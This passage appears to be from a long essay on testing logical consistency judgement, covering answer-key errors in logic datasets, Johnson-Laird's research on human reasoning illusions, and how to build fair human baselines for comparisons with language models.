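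DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation in the second stage, because it had already made its mistakes in the first. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place, and the conclusion was about winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, which made the conclusion trivial to prove. The two stages then agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

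Claude Opus 4.5 also classified 124 cases in which Lean accepted the proof but the answer was wrong according to the key. It judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. If the premises are translated faithfully and the proof is valid, the conclusion follows. So in each of those 95 cases, either Claude missed a bad translation, the key was faulty, or the English allowed more than one reading. We can't tell which from the count, but all three are reasons for caution about a key that depends on translation.

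Newer models may be better at translating text into logic. According to the abstract of *LogicSkills* on MCML's page, conventional models were good at judging whether arguments were valid but much worse at putting sentences into logical notation, while recent models trained to reason did well at both. Two people or models could also translate each text independently and compare the solver's results. This would catch careless errors, but not a misreading they shared.

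### Planting contradictions in real text

Generated puzzles look nothing like the documents in which people need to find contradictions, so researchers often alter a real article or story instead. If a report dates a fire to 3 May, they might add a later sentence that dates it to 5 May. They include both versions in the test, labelling the original consistent and the altered one inconsistent, and don't have to translate either into logic.

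When a test plants contradictions in existing documents and labels the originals "consistent", that label is correct only if the originals had no contradictions of their own. Real texts often do. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in *A Study in Scarlet* and in the leg in *The Sign of Four*. Suppose a test has 100 altered documents and 100 originals, and ten of the originals contain a contradiction that nobody has noticed. A judge who finds every contradiction will score 190 out of 200, because ten correct findings will be counted as false alarms, while a less careful judge who finds only the planted contradictions will score 200.

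The label "inconsistent" can fail too, because readers are good at finding ways for statements to fit together. Watson may simply have had two wounds. Most repairs of this kind involve a difference in time, speaker or sense:

- "The bakery is closed on Mondays" and "She bought bread there on Monday" can both be true if the bakery changed its hours.
- A news report can quote a minister who denies that anyone was hurt and a doctor who treated three people. The minister and the doctor contradict each other, but the report does not contradict itself.
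- "Marta has no family" and "Marta's brother visits on Sundays" fit together if "family" means children.

By the definition of consistency, a judge who notices a way for both sentences to be true and answers "consistent" is right, even if the editor who planted one of them meant it as a contradiction. But a determined reader can reconcile almost any pair of sentences by supposing that a name refers to two people. Test writers therefore have to decide how charitably judges should read and explain this to them, for example by telling them to assume that a name always refers to the same person. They can also write edits that allow fewer interpretations, by fixing the date and the speaker and using words with only one plausible sense.

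Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov were unusually careful in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, their 2025 study of plot holes. They took a fact established early in a human-written story and had a model rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original opening to the rewritten later part, which produced a story that contradicts itself. Because the whole later part fits the changed fact, the contradiction is less likely to stick out as a single odd sentence. People then screened out bad items.

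Human screening of this sort can confirm that a planted contradiction is real, but it does much less to show that the unaltered stories have none, because that requires searching each one from beginning to end. Requiring judges to identify the sentences that conflict also helps. A judge who flags an altered story for the wrong reason gets no credit, and one who finds a genuine contradiction in an unaltered story gives the researchers a specific claim to check.

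If a model wrote the planted passage, another model might also flag it because its style differs from the rest of the text, without detecting any contradiction. Researchers can test for this by planting consistent passages written in the same way and measuring how often judges flag them.

### Relying on experts

For many real documents, nobody knows the right answer in advance and no formula can determine it. Whether two clauses of a contract conflict depends on what they mean, and courts generally prefer a reading in which they don't conflict. Two good lawyers can disagree about this without either making a logical mistake. An answer key written by experts then records a professional judgement about interpretation, and a model whose answer differs from the key may have made an error or may just have interpreted the clause differently. Experts may also answer a slightly different question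 from the one on the test, as Thagard did with the Vincennes statements.

Experts sometimes get the answer wrong even when there is a right one. FOLIO is a collection of logic problems written by experts, and Kim and colleagues used 203 problems from its revised version. In some runs, they asked the models to prove a conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false. If both attempts succeed, either the two translations of the problem differ or the premises contradict each other, since anything can be proved from contradictory premises. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the problems where both attempts had succeeded and identified eight with faults in the dataset itself. One had the wrong label, and the other seven had premises that could not all be true.

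Eight out of 203 is about 4%, which might be an underestimate because the search covered only the problems on which both proofs had succeeded. A model produced the verdicts, and a logician could check them by hand. If they are right, people with training in logic wrote seven inconsistent sets of premises, and a revision of the dataset did not correct the errors. That is a reason to doubt that any expert answer key is perfect, particularly for a test of judging consistency.

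Adding more experts helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. But experts tend to have trouble with the same sentences, and if all three misread a clause in the same way, the vote will be unanimous and wrong. Such errors can also distort the comparison between judges, because another expert who misreads the clause that way would match the answer key, while a better judge would not.

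When a model's score is surprising, researchers often recheck the items on which it disagreed with the answer key. This corrects some errors in the key, but it can only raise the model's score. Suppose a model matches the key on 190 of 200 items, and a review of the ten disagreements finds that the key was wrong on four. The model's score rises to 194. If the model and the key are both wrong on five of the 190 items where they agree, the review misses those errors, and the model keeps five points it should have lost. A fair review would also include a random sample of the items on which they agreed, and the reviewers would not know which verdict came from the model.

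Experts can make their verdicts much easier to check by giving reasons in a standard form. If they call a set of statements consistent, they can describe a situation in which every statement is true. If they call it inconsistent, they can list the statements that conflict and any background assumptions they relied on, such as that two mentions of "the mayor" refer to the same person. Another reader can then check whether each statement is true in the described situation, or accept the logic behind a conflict but reject an assumption it depends on.

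## How well people judge consistency

People see some contradictions at once but miss others almost every time. Much of the research on why comes from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird of Princeton University and his collaborators. Most of their test items were only two or three sentences long, yet the share of people who judged an item correctly ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Imagining a situation in which everything is true

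According to Johnson-Laird and colleagues, people judge a set of statements by trying to imagine one situation in which all of them are true. If they succeed, they call the set consistent, and if they fail, they call it inconsistent. Psychologists call the imagined situation a mental model, which has nothing to do with language models. Take these statements about what is on a table:

- If there isn't an apple, there is a banana.
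- If there is a banana, there is a cherry.
- There isn't an apple and there is a cherry.

A reader starts by imagining a banana and no apple, then adds a cherry. The last statement is true of that table, so the set is consistent. Now replace "if" with "or":

- There is an apple or a banana.
- There is no banana, or there is a cherry.
- There is a cherry but no apple.

The two sets are logically equivalent under the textbook convention for "if". But the "or" version leads the reader to consider an apple first, which the last statement rules out, so the reader has to go back and try a banana. Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and colleagues compared eight problems of each type in *Illusions in reasoning about consistency* (*Science*, 2000). Their participants, 522 of the best high-school graduates in Italy, were 15 percentage points more accurate with "if" than with "or".

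Legrenzi, Girotto and Johnson-Laird (2003), in *Models of Consistency*, found a much larger gap. In one set of statements, a chair is saleable if and only if it is elegant, elegant if and only if it is stable, and saleable or stable or both. The obvious chair to imagine is saleable, elegant and stable, and all three statements are true of it. In another set, the chair is unsaleable if and only if it is inelegant, inelegant if and only if it is unstable, and again saleable or stable or both. The obvious chair is now unsaleable, inelegant and unstable, which makes the last statement false, so the reader has to imagine a different chair.

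People were right 97% of the time when the obvious situation made all the statements true and 39% when it did not. Negative words such as "unstable" don't explain the gap, because the researchers balanced them across the two conditions. The two sets of statements about a chair also have the same truth table, so their logic alone would not predict a difference in difficulty.

### The king, the queen and the ace

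The theory also holds that people picture what is true and leave out what is false. This saves memory and usually does no harm, but it causes trouble when a problem depends on something being false. Johnson-Laird and Goldvarg (1997), in *How to Make the Impossible Seem Possible*, gave 20 students problems about hands of cards. In one problem, exactly one of these statements is true and the other is false:

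- If there is a king, there is no ace.
- If there is a queen, there is no ace.

Half the students said the hand could not contain both a king and an ace. In other words, they judged "There is a king and an ace" to be inconsistent with the description of the hand. The table lists all eight possible hands.

| King? | Queen? | Ace? | "If king, no ace" | "If queen, no ace" | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
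| yes | yes | yes | false | false | no |
| yes | yes | no | true | true | no |
| yes | no | yes | false | true | yes |
| yes | no | no | true | true | no |
| no | yes | yes | true | false | yes |
| no | yes | no | true | true | no |
| no | no | yes | true | true | no |
| no | no | no | true | true | no |

The hand can contain both a king and an ace as long as it has no queen. It must contain an ace, because without one both statements would be true. The students did even worse on a question that depended on this. All 20 wrongly said that the hand could contain a king and no ace.

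The theory accounts for both mistakes. "If there is a king, there is no ace" brings to mind a king without an ace, and the statement about the queen brings to mind a queen without an ace. But one of the statements is false, and it can only be false if the hand contains an ace.

The complexity of the statements alone does not explain the errors, since 95% of the students saw that the hand could contain a queen and no king, and 80% saw that it could not lack both. Across the experiment, students answered 79% of such control questions correctly, against 22% of the questions designed to produce an illusion. They were about equally confident in both, so their confidence did not help them tell which answers to check.

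### Mistaking inconsistent sets for consistent ones

Leaving out what is false can also make an inconsistent set look consistent. Johnson-Laird and colleagues give this example:

- The tray is portable, or else it is not both beautiful and heavy.
- The tray is portable and not beautiful.

People generally take "or else" to mean that one part is true and the other false. They picture a portable tray, see that it fits the second sentence, and answer "consistent". But a tray that isn't beautiful can't be both beautiful and heavy, so both parts of the "or else" sentence are true, which "or else" rules out. If the second sentence is instead "The tray is not beautiful and not heavy", the set is consistent, because the tray need not be portable.

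Legrenzi and colleagues tested 459 people on six types of illusion and six types of control problem. Accuracy was 27% on the illusions and 86% on the controls, and only 11 people did better on the illusions than on the controls.

Kunze, Khemlani and colleagues (2010), in *Illusions of consistency in quantified assertions*, combined "or else" and "if and only if" with words such as "all" and "some". Their 28 online participants, none of them trained in logic, scored 80% on the controls and 29% on the illusions. None of the 28 matched the answer key on this pair, here slightly reworded:

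- Every artist is a barber, or else some barbers are artists.
- Every barber is an artist.

The pair is consistent, so all 28 participants were right, although the key lists it as inconsistent and the paper uses it as a worked example. Both sentences are true if Anna and Ben are the only artists and Ben is the only barber. In that case, some of the barbers are artists but not all the artists are barbers, so exactly one part of the "or else" sentence is true. The other sentence is true because all of the barbers are artists.

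Another item, at least as printed in the paper, has the same fault. It pairs "All of the artists are barbers, or else some of the artists are barbers" with "Some of the artists are not barbers". The answer key again lists the pair as inconsistent, and the 89% of participants who disagreed were right. Correcting the key for both items raises accuracy on the illusions from 29% to about 48%, which is still far below accuracy on the controls. Much of the apparent human failure therefore came from errors in the key.

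### "All", "some" and "none"

*The evaluation of the consistency of quantified assertions* (Ragni, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2013) reports three experiments, each with about 25 people recruited online. Participants read sets of three statements about occupations and decided whether all three could be true at the same time. In one experiment, they judged consistent sets correctly 95% of the time when the third statement fitted the situation people were likely to imagine first, and 65% of the time when they had to change that situation.

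Another of the experiments used 44 consistent sets, and accuracy ranged from 100% down to 10%. Everyone accepted that some actors could be waiters, some waiters singers and some actors singers. Only 10% accepted this set:

- All of the actors are waiters.
- Some of the waiters are not singers.
- All of the actors are singers.

The statements "all the actors are waiters," "all the actors sing" and "some of the waiters don't sing" are consistent, because the waiters who don't sing may not be actors. People tend to picture the actors and the waiters as the same group, so they take a waiter who doesn't sing to be an actor who doesn't sing. The consistency is much easier to see with familiar content. All poodles are dogs and some dogs are not white, but all the poodles could still be white.

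Ragni and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn the situation people first imagine into one that makes all three statements true. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, depending on the set, when no changes were needed, and from 10% to 71% when four or more were needed.

Sets of statements are also harder to judge when they rule out more kinds of people. Three occupations give eight kinds, such as an actor who sings but doesn't wait tables. In the experiment that tested this, accuracy averaged about 97% on sets that ruled out none of the eight, 73% on sets that ruled out two, and 38% on sets that ruled out three. The 38% excludes a set that the paper prints as consistent but is actually inconsistent: all of the actors are waiters, none of the waiters are singers, and some of the singers are actors.

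These scores partly reflect memory, because the first two statements disappeared from the screen before the third appeared. A language model normally has all three in its prompt.

### Whether the wrong answers are errors

Some psychologists think people reason with rules like those of formal logic. People could use such rules to judge consistency by picking a statement and trying to prove its negation from the others, although Ragni and colleagues acknowledge that no rule theorist has proposed this procedure. One proof would show that a set is inconsistent, but people would have to try every possible proof and fail before concluding that it is consistent. They should therefore recognise inconsistent sets faster than consistent ones, but according to Ragni and colleagues, experiments with "if" and "or" have found that they don't. Rules that are always valid also don't explain why so many people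 give the same wrong answer.

People may also understand the words differently from the experimenter, which is a more serious challenge. *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions* (Espino, Orenes and Moreno-Ríos, 2024) describes a theory that people judge an "if" statement by supposing its condition is true, and treat the statement as irrelevant when the condition is false. On this theory, "If there is a queen, there is no ace" is neither true nor false of a hand without a queen.

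This reading gives the answers that counted as errors in the card problem. If a hand has a king but no queen or ace, the king statement is true and the queen statement doesn't apply. A person looking for one true statement will therefore accept a king without an ace. They will reject a king with an ace, because the king statement is then false and the queen statement can't be true of a hand with an ace. This reading also gives the correct answers to both control questions.

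This reading doesn't fully excuse the students, because the problem also required one statement to be false. On this reading, one statement could be true and the other false only if the hand had a king and a queen and an ace were both present and absent, which is impossible. The students must therefore still have neglected that requirement.

The meaning of "if" also can't explain illusions that don't use the word. Johnson-Laird and Goldvarg told students that only one of three statements was true: there is a nine or a ten or both, there is a queen or a ten or both, and there is a six or an ace or both. They then asked whether there could be a ten. Almost everyone says yes, but the answer is no, because a ten would make two of the statements true. Half the problems of this type contained no "if", and students got 1% of all of them right.

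"Or else" can mislead in the same way. One item from the *Science* paper describes a table with "a pin and/or a bolt" on it, or else a bolt and a nail, then adds that there is a bolt and a nail. If "or else" allows both parts to be true, the set is consistent, and the people who said so were right. Legrenzi and colleagues therefore replaced "or else" with "Only one of the following assertions is true", and the illusions persisted. Kunze and colleagues found that people also called consistent "or else" sets inconsistent, with only 36% right. Reading "or else" as allowing both parts to be true can't explain that error, because allowing more possibilities never makes a consistent set inconsistent.

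Small changes of wording can still change the answers a great deal. Espino and colleagues used problems with the same structure as this one, in which only one statement is true:

- If the combination is concealed, the cashier is killed.
- If the combination is not concealed, the cashier is killed.

By the textbook convention, the cashier survives because one of the statements has to be false, but most people conclude that the cashier is killed. When the researchers replaced "if" with "only if", as in "The combination is concealed only if the cashier is killed", people mostly answered that the cashier may or may not be killed, although logicians treat the two wordings as equivalent. The mental-model account predicted this change in answers. Neither account predicted that people would choose the two answers about equally often when the wording was "if and only if".

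I would therefore call an answer an error only when the instructions make the intended reading clear. Researchers can ask anyone who answers "consistent" to describe a situation that makes all the statements true, as Legrenzi and colleagues did with the chairs. The description helps show whether the person reasoned badly or read a word differently.

### What helps people

Some fairly simple instructions reduce the errors. Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2000), in *Illusions in modal reasoning*, told people to check their conclusions against the requirement that only one statement was true, and the illusions became weaker. In *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning*, people had to work out what would follow if the first statement were true and the second false, and then the reverse. This eliminated the gap between illusions and control problems. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2009) reduced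 the illusions by having people draw additional inferences as they reasoned.

So low scores on these items don't show a fixed limit on human ability. It is also unfair to compare people who receive only the question with a model whose prompt tells it to consider each case in turn.

People also judge consistency better when they see the statements together. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo looked for conflicts among people's existing beliefs by asking 500 American adults short series of questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. In this order, 20.5% of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% when the general question about mammals came first and the one about whales' hair came last.

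Some of these people may have changed how they interpreted a question rather than held conflicting beliefs. In a second study, with 274 people, Sommer and Lombrozo asked participants why they had or hadn't revised their answers. Of those whose answers were inconsistent, 42% blamed their own answers and 56% blamed their interpretation of a question. By the strictest count, 8% of all participants gave inconsistent answers, chose to revise them and accepted that an answer had been wrong. When people with inconsistent answers revised them, 97% of the revisions made the answers more consistent.

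These experiments measure people's own consistency, which is different from how well they judge the consistency of written statements. But the results suggest that people often miss a conflict because they never think of the conflicting beliefs at the same time. People don't face this difficulty in a test that prints three statements side by side.

### How the choice of items can decide the result

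Suppose a model gets 80% right on both the illusions and the controls from Legrenzi and colleagues' experiment. People scored 86% on the controls, so they would beat the model on a test made up only of controls. If half the items were illusions, people would average 56.5% and the model would look far better. They would score about the same if one item in ten were an illusion.

People got only 27% of the illusions right, while random guessing would get 50%. They scored this low because the psychologists used a computer program based on their theory to find problems that people would get wrong. Such problems are useful for testing a theory of human reasoning, but a test made from them is biased against people. Everyday documents also rarely state that exactly one of two sentences is true.

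Scores depend on who is tested as well as on the problems. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) compares results from two studies in which people drew conclusions from pairs of "or" statements. When only one part of each statement could be true, about 75% of Princeton students' conclusions were right, compared with just over 20% of the public's. When both parts could be true, the scores fell to under 30% for the students and under 5% for the public.

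A single average could make the same model look superhuman or ordinary, depending on the mix of items. Anyone comparing a model with people should therefore report both sets of scores for each type of item and explain how they chose the mix.

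## How to build a fair human baseline

Most of the experiments described so far were designed to explain how people reason, not to produce a human score to compare with a model's. A researcher who wants such a score has to decide whom to test, how to prepare and pay them, and what help to allow. Each decision changes the human score, sometimes by enough to change whether people or the model scores higher.

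### Weak baselines in earlier claims

SuperGLUE is a set of ten tests of English understanding from 2019. By 2023, the best systems outscored people on six of them. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023; "NLU" is natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined where the human scores came from. On one test, BoolQ, the systems answered 3,245 yes-or-no questions, but people answered only 100 of them. The human score was based on the majority vote of five online workers, all of whom had scored at or above the median in a practice round. On another test, it was an average of individual scores. Workers' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one test to $23.75 on others.

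Low pay probably lowered the human scores, which favours the models, but screening and majority votes probably raised them. The resulting scores represent neither a typical person's performance nor an expert's.

CommitmentBank, another of the ten, comes close to testing consistency. In one item, a speaker says she doesn't think anyone has made a film of a certain author's books, and asks what the other speaker thinks. According to the answer key, this rules out such a film. But her remark is consistent with such a film existing, since she might not know about it. Declerck and colleagues noticed that many items follow this pattern, with "I don't think" signalling the answer "false". A careful reader therefore loses points on items that a system can get right by learning the pattern from training examples.

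Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not show whether the systems were superhuman. Models have improved greatly since then, but comparing them with a weak human baseline is still unreliable.

Human baselines are still poorly documented, at least in tests that ask questions about images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced such tests. Fifty-two reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit. Some of the papers may have left out details of careful work, but readers can't tell.

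A short checklist would prevent most of these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, calls for the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Researchers without a human baseline must explain why. Declerck and colleagues would add pay, training, and each participant's answers, so that others can recalculate the human score differently.

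### Whom to test

The wording of the claim determines which people to test. A claim about experts requires a sample of experts. For a claim about people in general, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. University students are easier to recruit, but the Princeton students in the last section did far better than the public on the same kind of problem.

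Several groups can also take the same test. *A2RBench* (2026), a test of abstract reasoning, compared Gemini 3 Pro with five doctoral students in computer science, five undergraduates in the same subject and five from other subjects. The 15 participants got 69% of the 108 tasks right overall, and the model got 40%. The paper calls the human result a stratified baseline, not a universal human level.

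But five people are too few to represent a group. If one of them scores 20 points higher than another recruit would have, the group's average rises by four points. The number needed depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect, so the researcher should calculate it before the study. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study of people's interactions with AI, based its preregistered sample size on such a calculation. It also ran pilot sessions with 80 people and left their data out of the results.

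Recruiting online is cheap, but regular participants may already know the puzzles. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), which used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, asked its 471 participants which items they had seen before and reported results with and without an adjustment for familiarity. Models may also have been trained on published puzzles, so writing new ones is fairer than adjusting only the human score.

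Participants may also ask a chatbot for the answers. A ban on chatbots is hard to enforce remotely, and AI agents can now complete online surveys by themselves. Supervised sessions cost more, but they make it much more likely that people answer the questions themselves.

Screening also changes the population being measured. Requiring fluent English is reasonable for a test in English, but requiring a good practice score limits the sample to adults who are good at the task. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 80% and a standard deviation of 10 points. If practice scores perfectly predicted test scores, admitting only the top half would raise the average to about 88%. That is fine if the claim is about capable people, but researchers have to report the screening.

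### Preparing, paying and timing them

Training can make a large difference on consistency problems, since even a reminder to check that only one statement is true weakened the illusions in earlier experiments. Some practice is desirable, because otherwise the test partly measures how fast people work out what the researcher wants. For its expert baseline, *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about AI research, paid each of its 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This kind of baseline gets harder to beat as more experts attempt each task.

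People also learn during a test, even without feedback, while a model that starts a new conversation for every item does not. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) avoided this problem by recruiting a new participant for every instance. A cheaper method is to give people and the model the same practice items with answers, and to shuffle the test items so that learning does not favour one type of item.

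Pay should reward accuracy. People paid only by the hour have little reason to check an answer that feels right, and the illusions made people confident in wrong answers. *Time Machine Experiments* gave a £2 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants. But people who doubt they can reach the top tenth may not try, so a small payment for every correct answer is probably better.

Time limits can change the result of the comparison. Kang and colleagues showed people 960 image questions under four conditions and gave the same questions to 20 models. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, they got 67% right, and 13 models beat them. When they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and 6 models beat them. Glimpsing a picture is very different from reading a page of statements, but a deadline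 of 20 seconds per set could easily have a similar effect on a consistency test. Long sessions are also a problem. *AwarenessBench* (2026), whose human test could take up to five hours, recommended a break every 60 to 90 minutes.

Attention checks catch people who click without reading. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, mixed in dummy scenarios that told people which option to choose. This is better than using an easy logic problem, since excluding everyone who fails one removes weak reasoners along with careless ones. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, excluded 20 of 162 participants who failed more than one of five checks or averaged under a second per answer. Such rules are harmless if the researcher sets them beforehand, but someone who chooses the cut-off after seeing the scores can move the human average in either direction.

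The same goes for dropping items. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave each of 315 questions to four people, who got 80.3% right. They then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with ambiguous or faulty ones. People scored 90.8% on the remaining 136.

Part of that rise is due to luck. Suppose all 315 questions were equally hard, and each person had an 80.3% chance of solving any of them. Bad luck would still make some questions look harder, and removing those would raise these four people's score to about 88%, although four new people would again score about 80%. Each question also had to be one that at least one model got wrong in a trial run. This selection suited Kelly and colleagues, who wanted to find easy questions that models sometimes fail. But a study of whether models or people are better should test a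 new group of people on the final questions.

### Paper, solvers and discussion

Consistency problems strain memory, so pen and paper help. With them, someone can solve the problem about the king, the queen and the ace by filling in a truth table of eight rows. Kelly and colleagues allowed pen and paper but banned calculators, code and web search, to match models that had no tools. *AwarenessBench* also allowed calculators and translation software. Banning pen and paper makes sense only if the claim is about what people can do in their heads.

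Giving people a solver changes the task much more, because the only mistakes they can then make are in translating the problem into logic. A fair comparison would give the model the same solver.

Combining several people's verdicts can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the method. The table shows how groups of five would score, based on the scores in Legrenzi and colleagues' experiment, if every problem of a type were equally hard and people erred independently. The last column assumes that one person with the right answer can always convince the rest.

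| Type of problem | One person | Majority vote of five | Five people after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 86% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Illusion | 27% | 13% | 79% |

A majority vote makes the illusions worse, because most people make the same mistake. Discussion could reverse this, since anyone who finds a situation in which all the statements are true can describe it to the others. It is generous to assume that this would persuade them, because someone who is confidently wrong may win some arguments. A claim that a model beats "a group of people" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the group reached its verdicts.

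### Giving the model the same test

*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises the psychologist Chaz Firestone's advice for comparing people with neural networks: put human limits on the machines, put machine limits on the people, and adapt the task to each. For a consistency test, this might mean taking away the model's programming tool, keeping people off the web, and letting them press a button where the model types a word.

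Instructions are the easiest thing to match. *GAIN* gave people the same instructions as the models, except for how to enter the answer. If the model's prompt defines "consistent", explains how to read "if" and includes four worked examples, people should get those too. They should also get any background text the model gets, such as the summary GPT-4 had in the Vincennes comparison with a single expert.

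People and models also need to see the same answer options. Kang and colleagues gave people some questions with two options and then with the original two to five. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points with the longer lists, mainly because guessing became harder.

Reasoning effort, meaning how much reasoning a model does before it answers, is roughly equivalent to the time a person is given. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbolic tasks than on images, so testing a model at a low setting would probably understate its skill at judging statements. A researcher who gives people unlimited time should therefore test the model at a high setting. Reporting results at a low setting as well shows how much the extra reasoning helps.

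The number of attempts is easy to overlook when comparing models with people. The best five models in Kelly and colleagues' tests got 96 to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to answer a question and three close variants four times each and get all sixteen answers right. There is no comparable human figure, because each person answered only the original question, once. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time and made mistakes at random would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time. So a model can fail this stricter test fairly often and still be steadier than people.

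Models sometimes refuse to answer or give an answer that the scoring program can't read. Suppose a model gets 176 of 200 verdicts right, gets 4 wrong and gives 20 unreadable answers. It scores 88% if the unreadable answers count as wrong, and 98% if the researcher drops them. Kelly and colleagues gave empty answers a zero. This is sensible for a system people will rely on, as long as a person who skips a question also gets a zero. But if most of the 20 failures come from a rule about punctuation, the researcher should fix the rule and run the test again, because people who answer by pressing buttons can't make that mistake.

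### Whether people may reread the statements

A dispute about short English puzzles shows how much presentation can matter. In 2024, Dentella and colleagues reported that people, with 90% accuracy, understood the puzzles much better than language models did. In a typical puzzle, Cleo kissed Alice, Mary kissed both of them, and the question is whether anyone kissed Mary. The expected answer is "no".

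In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to 120 people. Half saw the statements and the question together and got 85.2% right. The other half saw the question only after the statements had disappeared and got 73.0% right. An earlier version of the paper, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), reported scores of 81% for GPT-4 and 76% for the open model Falcon. Both models therefore scored above the people who couldn't reread the statements but below those who could. The reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 scored above both groups.

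Rakshit and colleagues prefer the condition without rereading because, they argue, people normally take in language once, in order. That may be right for everyday comprehension, but a test of consistency should allow rereading, because people look back at earlier clauses when they check a contract, and the model has access to the whole text. The human score to beat with rereading would be 85.2%.

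The human score of 85.2% is still below the original 90%. Rakshit and colleagues point out that Dentella and colleagues had counted two very easy attention checks in the human score. But the checks made up only 5% of the questions, so even if everyone got them right, they would raise 85.2% to only 85.9%. Most of the gap must have another cause, such as a difference between the two groups of people.

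Dentella and colleagues had probably underestimated the models too. Rakshit and colleagues asked 350 new people to judge 840 of the models' longer answers. At least 80% of the judges called an answer right in 191 cases where it had originally been coded as wrong, and called it wrong in 54 cases where it had been coded as right. Correcting both kinds of error would raise the models' overall accuracy on these answers by about 16 points.

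Some of the expected answers are doubtful. The statements about Cleo, Alice and Mary don't mention anyone kissing Mary, but they don't rule it out, so "Someone kissed Mary" is consistent with all of them. On a similar puzzle, a model got no credit for answering that the text didn't settle the matter, although in strict logic it was right. Before comparing scores, a researcher has to decide whether to treat anything the text doesn't mention as false, and tell both the people and the model.

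Rakshit and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that the open model Llama-2-70B gave to each possible answer. The expected answer was the more probable one on every puzzle, even though the model's written answers were often wrong. This is evidence about what the model can do, but people can't be scored this way, so a comparison of models and people should use the verdicts each gives.

### Asking missed questions again

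When people score badly, they may have been guessing. Studdiford and Lupyan faced this problem with 433 questions about everyday events, such as whether a painting to the north of someone is still to the north after they turn around. The 142 participants got 71% right, against 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2. They call the best models they tested superhuman, which here means better than the average online participant.

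Studdiford and Lupyan then tested a second group, which they report as 70 people in one place and 49 in another. People who missed a question saw it again later and had to explain their second answer. Missing a question once multiplied the odds of missing it again by 3.84. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that guessing and inattention do not fully explain the errors.

The 3.84 is weaker evidence than it seems. People who know the answers to half the questions and toss a coin for the rest would get 75% right. On a second attempt, they would miss half of the questions they missed the first time, but only a sixth of the questions they first got right, because they knew most of those answers. The odds of a miss would be five times as high after a first miss as after a first correct answer, even though every error was a guess. Studdiford and Lupyan's statistical model allowed for some people being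 better and some questions being harder, but not for a particular person happening to know a particular answer.

On questions with two options, a better measure is how often people repeat an error. People who are guessing will repeat about half of their errors, while people with a settled wrong answer will repeat nearly all of theirs. The test should also repeat some questions that people got right, or participants may realise that a repeated question means they made a mistake.

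Accuracy far below 50% is the clearest sign that people aren't guessing, and Studdiford and Lupyan found such cases. In one follow-up question, a stew is on the table and someone turns on the stove. The expected answer was that the stew gets colder, but under 1% of people chose "colder" over "warmer". When the stew was replaced with coffee, 79% chose "colder". A stable answer isn't necessarily bad reasoning, though, since people may have assumed that whoever turned on the stove was going to heat the stew.

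### A comparison built on eight questions

In *Human-Level Reasoning?*, Moreira (2025) compared 15 models with 80 people at Brazilian universities on eight puzzles about logic and patterns. The models averaged 73.4% and the people 69.6%. Professors scored 83.1%, well above the models, while students scored 63.1%.

With so few questions, a single question can decide the outcome. The sixth asked for the Spanish name of a month, given examples that paired Portuguese abbreviations with Spanish names. Every model got it right, but only 31% of the people did, probably because many didn't notice that the names were Spanish. Without that question, people would lead the models by 75.1% to 69.5%.

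The fifth question gave numbers for January, February and March and asked for May. The expected answer was 254, which is the square of the month's position (25) followed by the number of letters in its Portuguese name (4). Many models fitted a quadratic to the three numbers and answered 229, which is defensible because some quadratic passes through any three such points. Two of the models that answered 229 and one that answered 163 got full marks for the whole test, but the only model that answered 254 did not.

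The conditions also differed for models and people. Moreira asked the models to explain their reasoning, gave half marks for correct reasoning with a wrong answer, and kept the better of two runs for each model. People had one attempt, and Moreira collected only their final answers. Keeping the better run could only help the models, though it may have made little difference because the two runs rarely differed in correctness.

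The study shows that professors and students can differ by 20 points on the same questions. It can't show whether models reason better than people, and adding another thousand participants would not help much because they would only make the human score on the same eight questions more precise.

### When unequal conditions are fair

The model and the people should sometimes work under different conditions, because the real choice is between two unequal services. Suppose a law firm wants to find contradictions in a 200-page contract. It can run a model with a solver for ten minutes at a cost of $5, or pay a junior lawyer $600 for three hours. The lawyer would do better with a week, but the firm wouldn't pay for that. A fair test gives each the time and tools they would have in practice, and records the contradictions found, the false alarms and the cost.

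If the model wins, the firm has a good reason to use it. But the result doesn't mean that the model judges consistency better than lawyers, because the lawyer worked under a deadline and without the solver that the model had.

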